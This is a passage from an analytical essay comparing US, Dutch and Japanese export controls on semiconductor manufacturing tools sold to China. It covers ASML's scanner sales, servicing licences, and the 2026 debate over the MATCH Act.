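A larger extension followed in January 2025, in the last days of Estevez's term. Klever signed it on 13 January, and it took effect on 1 April. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) adds certain machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers and certain machines that measure overlay to within half a nanometre. Fabs use these inspection and measuring tools to find what went wrong and where, so they can raise a poor yield. The amendment also covers more deposition and cleaning equipment, and software for designing the masks used in DUV lithography.

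One of the new entries, which concerns scanners that Chinese fabs already own, requires a licence for equipment that would raise a listed scanner's output by as little as 1 percent. That threshold covers almost any upgrade meant to increase an installed machine's wafer output. The government replaced the whole list again in November 2025, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025).

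### Servicing

When Estevez asked the allies in early 2024 to restrict servicing, ASML already needed Dutch licences for much of that work. Since September 2023, the Dutch regulation had covered specially designed parts, software and technology for the newer scanners, including scanners ASML had sold before then. News reports said the allies' rules did not restrict servicing, which was true in the sense that ASML's engineers could keep working in China.

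In late August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would not renew some of these licences when they expired at the end of the year. According to van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*, the decision was thought to concern ASML's best immersion machines. It followed an American threat to stop the servicing unilaterally if the Netherlands and Japan did not stop it themselves.

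The government never confirmed the report. On 10 September the foreign ministry said that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it had already sold, which now included the 1970i and 1980i. The ministry also indicated that it was not planning further curbs on servicing (AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024)). In October, Klever told Dassen that a licence requirement did not mean the government would stop granting licences. When Roelien Kamminga and Claire Martens-America asked how many licences for parts were about to expire, Klever would not comment on individual licences.

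In March 2025 ASML said that it would continue maintenance in China and expand its existing centre in Beijing (Pandaily's *ASML* (2025)). The Dutch rules still contained no general ban on servicing in November 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), a report on an American bill that would impose one. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the bill (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

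Japan or the Netherlands may still have refused some export applications quietly. A government that judges each application in private can impose the selective limits Estevez had asked for without announcing them, or it can approve everything, and outsiders cannot tell which it did.

Japan seems to have made no comparable public decision in 2024. Its order partly covers servicing, because both a listed machine and the technology for using it need a licence for export to China.

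### The three sets of rules in December 2024

The table compares the main controls on tools for an advanced fab in China.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What creates the need for a licence | Type of machine, buyer's activity, or involvement of a US person | Type of machine | Type of machine |
| China named in the rules | Yes | No | No |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Defers to the exporting country if it has its own control | Licence if overlay is 2.40 nm or less | Licence whatever the overlay |
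| Unlisted machines | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Servicing | Licence for US firms and for US parts | Licence for special parts, software and technology for listed machines | Licence for technology used with listed machines |

Suppose a Chinese-owned fab making 7-nanometre logic chips wants a new immersion scanner, an etching machine that is not on Japan's list, and a repair visit for an ASML scanner it bought in 2021. The fab is not on the Entity List, the suppliers send no American staff, and none of the countries' general controls on military use applies.

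If the new scanner is an ASML NXT:1980i, ASML needs a Dutch licence but not an American one, because the Dutch control replaces the American one. The Dutch government could in principle grant one. But AJOT reported that ASML had told Chinese customers not to expect licences for its most advanced DUV machines after 1 January 2024, so Klever's distinction between controlling exports and restricting them did not help those buyers much. If the fab turned to Nikon instead, METI would decide.

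The fab can buy the etching machine without a licence from any government if it ships from Japan and contains few American parts. The American rule of December 2024 extended American controls to more foreign-made tools but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands. A similar machine from Lam Research for the same production line would need an American licence, which BIS would almost certainly refuse.

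Whether the repair needs a Dutch licence depends on what the engineer brings. Assume that the scanner from 2021 is also a 1980i. ASML could sell it without a Dutch licence at the time, but since September 2024 it has needed one to send specially designed parts, software or technology for it. An engineer who carried only ordinary tools and shared no controlled technology would seem to fall outside the regulation, though few serious repairs are that simple. American law does not stop ASML's Dutch engineer from going, but it requires a licence for American parts. If the fault is in the light source and the replacement comes from Cymer in San Diego, ASML also needs an American licence.

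## How closely the allies aligned, and whether compulsion would have done more

Chris McGuire made the fullest case against the allies' rules in testimony to a House subcommittee on 20 November 2025. He had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, accepted that the allies' controls on sales to China as a whole were aligned with the American ones, though he thought both sets still let China buy some DUV scanners it needed for advanced chips. He objected that the allies had not matched the other American controls.

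Allied firms, unlike American ones, could freely sell most machines that were not on a control list to advanced fabs. BIS had put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which blocked American parts, but Japanese firms could still supply those toolmakers with anything not specially designed for a listed machine. Engineers from allied companies were also still working inside SMIC and Huawei plants. McGuire thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. He gave no evidence, but if he was right, servicing was the most important gap, because ending it would shrink China's existing capacity, while refusing new sales would only stop that capacity from growing.

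Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Senator Alex Padilla had already complained to Estevez that American toolmakers were quickly losing market share to allied firms. Both politicians represent California, home of Lam and KLA. In a letter dated 13 August 2024, they wrote that those firms' governments licensed far more leniently and had nothing like the Entity List (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). They asked Estevez to use "all forms of leverage" on the allies and offered to support tariffs on allied products that competed with American ones.

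Lofgren and Padilla also wanted Estevez to pause new American controls until he had shown that these would not damage US firms. McGuire wanted wider controls. Estevez had said in 2022 that a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere, which is closer to Lofgren and Padilla's position.

### Whether the gap mattered

In October 2022, Estevez thought he had time to negotiate because only American firms made the eleven tools on the new US list. Lofgren and Padilla's best counterexample involves a different machine. They wrote that Lam had a world monopoly on certain machines for etching memory chips until late 2022, when it had to leave YMTC, China's largest NAND maker. Tokyo Electron, which was already working in the same fab, developed similar technology in an "extremely short timeframe" and replaced Lam in the Chinese market.

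This undermines the idea that an American monopoly allows several years for diplomacy, though it does not strictly refute Estevez, because his eleven tools were all for deposition. The letter gives no dates or sales figures for Tokyo Electron's machine, and a product that appeared so quickly was probably already in development. Japan's 2023 list also includes some etching machines of the kind NAND makers use, so Lofgren and Padilla were not quite right that only the United States controlled memory tools, although METI may have granted export licences for them.

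Their other example is weaker. They wrote that Tokyo Electron had taken the world market for a type of EUV inspection from KLA. China has no EUV production to inspect, so KLA must have lost most of those sales elsewhere.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan report published by the House Select Committee on the CCP in October 2025, has the best sales figures, based on data from the five largest toolmakers. It counts sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on the Entity List or one of two other US government lists, and their known affiliates. The three American toolmakers' sales to companies restricted at the time fell 56 percent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. In 2024, Tokyo Electron sold such companies $1.23 billion of equipment and ASML sold them $2.98 billion.

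Tokyo Electron's figure is better evidence of backfilling than ASML's, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. No American firm makes lithography scanners, so most of ASML's figure is not backfilling.

The committee found that the restricted companies' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue grew by 50 percent. McGuire seems to have misread this as growth in the two firms' total Chinese revenue, which he told Congress had risen by only 50 percent while their sales to these companies more than tripled. If sales tripled and the share rose by half, total Chinese revenue must have roughly doubled, so the shift towards restricted buyers was smaller than McGuire suggested. Some of that shift also comes from the way the committee counted. YMTC joined the Entity List only in December 2022, for example, so most of its purchases that year would not count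 as sales to a listed company.

American toolmakers lost sales to particular fabs but continued to sell heavily in China. McGuire put the three firms' Chinese sales at over $20 billion in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with Lofgren and Padilla's warning of a "death spiral". Lam's sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that new Chinese companies were buying in place of the restricted ones. These fabs were not on the Entity List until December 2024, so Lam could sell to them without the licence a listing would have required.

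BIS also approved some sales to the companies it had listed. Two toolmakers gave the committee their applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates from 2021 to 2024, and BIS had approved 149 of the 262. The approvals were very likely for older types of chip production, but the American system that critics wanted the allies to match was still more permissive than the term "presumption of denial" suggests.

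### ASML's sales and SMIC's limits

China's share of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. McGuire put China's purchases at 90 machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The critics saw this as the clearest sign that the Dutch rules had failed.

After the Dutch restricted the newest machines, Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and 2100i fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Dutch rule worked on the machines it covered, but Chinese fabs bought the next best model instead, which can also make 7-nanometre chips, though less efficiently.

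McGuire called the purchases stockpiling, and controls that tighten a little each year give customers a reason to buy early. ASML said in 2023 that it was filling a backlog, having delivered less than half of what Chinese customers had ordered over the previous two years. A backlog explains the jump in 2023 better than the one in 2024. Both explanations imply that purchases would later fall, and they did. China provided 36 percent of ASML's sales by value in 2024. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico figure of nearly a third of revenue for 2025, and *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) puts the share at about a fifth by December 2026. Either way, the machines are now in China and can make chips for as long as someone maintains them.

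Negotiation was slow, and more than nineteen months passed between the 2023 understanding and the Dutch licence requirement for the 1980i in September 2024. But forcing the allies to copy the American rules would have allowed most 1980i sales to China to continue. When Washington claimed control over the machine in October 2023, it restricted only sales to advanced fabs. Other Chinese fabs could keep buying it, and the committee reported that the orders were supposedly for those fabs. Stopping these sales would also have required a stricter American rule, such as the ban McGuire requested on selling any DUV machine to any buyer in China.

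The controls still seem to have constrained SMIC. The committee found that Chinese revenue and capacity in advanced logic chips, most of it at SMIC, had grown little since 2020. It cited a US government estimate that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them in 2025, although one outside analysis estimated 800,000. American companies expected to make and deploy over 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them much more powerful than Huawei's. McGuire said that China could not make anything better than 7-nanometre logic chips at scale, and that it had gone from two generations behind the leading manufacturers in 2019 to three.

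It is hard to say how much better the controls would have worked with full alignment. SMIC was probably stuck at 7 nanometres mostly because it lacked EUV machines. Allied tools and servicing affected how many chips it could make at that level and how many of them worked. McGuire expected China's existing capacity to decline without servicing, but he did not estimate by how much. The committee noted that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory might be limiting Huawei's output, in which case more scanners at SMIC would not have helped Huawei much.

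### The threat of July 2024 and the rule of December

On 17 July 2024, Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies they might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that a planned American rule would exempt Japan and the Netherlands. After that, in late August, news outlets reported that the Dutch government would let some servicing licences lapse, and in early September it extended its export controls to ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines.

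Given the timing, the threat may well have hurried the Dutch, but Washington's October 2023 claim over licensing decisions is the better example of pressure working. That claim had already taken effect, and the Dutch could take the decisions back by writing a rule of their own, which gave them a motive for the extension that predated the threat. By September they also had good reason to think they would be exempt. Japan faced the same threat and made no comparable public move, though it already controlled those scanners.

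BIS published the new rule on 2 December 2024. It covered the machines that the United States already restricted for all of China, and any tool going to certain advanced fabs on the Entity List. In those cases, BIS claimed control over a foreign-made machine if it contained any American content or a single chip made with American technology or equipment. Every modern chip tool contains such chips, so a company could hardly avoid the rule by redesigning its product.

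That weakens Estevez's 2022 argument about companies designing out American parts. Under the December rule, removing those parts would not help unless the company also found chips from a supply chain with no American technology, which McGuire thought effectively impossible.

BIS exempted products from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. A machine that Tokyo Electron built in Japan was outside the rule, while one that a Japanese company's subsidiary built in Malaysia could fall under it. According to McGuire, BIS issued the rule because American and allied firms had been selling to listed fabs through such subsidiaries, and it exempted the allies because it was still urging them to tighten their own controls. The Dutch extended their list again in January 2025, six weeks after the rule, but not to ordinary machines or to servicing in general.

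McGuire wanted BIS to suspend the exemptions and restore each country's once its controls fully matched US controls. He compared this to the 2022 coalition against Russia, though the governments in that coalition already wanted to punish Russia. As evidence that the rule worked, he noted that American toolmakers had slowed their sales to restricted fabs in the three months after it came out. But BIS had added several of those fabs to the Entity List at the same time, which restricted American exports directly, so the slowdown may have had little to do with foreign-made goods. It also isn't evidence of how the Dutch or Japanese governments would respond to losing their exemptions.

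ASML and Tokyo Electron would probably obey an American rule, because they depend on American components. BIS would have to check whether they did, and Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that other witnesses at McGuire's hearing warned that the agency was short of staff. BIS would need more help from Dutch and Japanese officials just after overruling their governments.

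### From talks in 2025 to the MATCH Act

The Trump administration also began with negotiation. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that its officials had met Japanese and Dutch counterparts to discuss stopping Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining chip tools in China. No public agreement followed, and a month later ASML announced that it would expand its repair centre in Beijing. A year after the talks, according to India Weekly, the leaders of two House committees were still asking the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on all the tools and parts that China could not make. The critics' best evidence is that persuasion had not closed the servicing gap under two presidents.

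In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which comes close to what McGuire had proposed. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chip tools in China. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment. The bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do.

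Removing the department's discretion makes the threat more believable than the one in July 2024, which officials softened within weeks. It also leaves officials less to bargain with. In 2024, Estevez asked for limits on only the more difficult servicing work, and an official bound by the MATCH Act might not be able to accept such a partial concession.

The Dutch government has so far resisted the bill. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, went to Washington in June 2026 to discuss it, the second such visit by Dutch ministers in a short time, and came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the foreign ministry said that each country should set its own export rules and extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium,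 Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" (Politico, relayed by Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

Šefčovič also said there was no leakage from Europe's controls. That is fair if he meant illegal shipments. The select committee did not accuse ASML of breaking any law, but it found that the company had sold almost $3 billion of equipment in one year to companies on American lists. The bill's sponsors want to close that gap.

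Japan's government seems to have said little in public about the bill, although Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure as ASML.

Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk, while 葉 cited a JPMorgan estimate that the controls would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. ASML might recover some of the lost sales in other countries. Peter Wennink, when he ran ASML, said that if China could not expand, "the fabs would be built somewhere else".

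ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has a different objection, that limiting sales would make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. The select committee had answered this argument a year earlier, writing that Beijing already treats homegrown tools as a top priority and that Chinese toolmakers may be unable to absorb more state money. But a ban would also give those toolmakers customers who had preferred ASML or Tokyo Electron, which state money alone cannot do. Chinese firms' share of their home market had already risen from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly in machines other than lithography.

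The MATCH Act's prospects improved late in 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defence bill. The White House opposed all three in August, according to Semafor, and has since told European officials that the MATCH Act is Congress's own initiative. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate banking committee, approved adding three export-control bills to the defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the text could appear within days. As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was not yet law, and Congress was aiming for a final vote before its holiday recess.

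If the 150 days began at the end of December, they would run out at the end of May 2027. Even willing allies might find that deadline hard to meet. Japan's first controls took effect 177 days after the 2023 understanding and the Dutch ones after 217, even though those rules were narrower and both governments had already agreed to write them.
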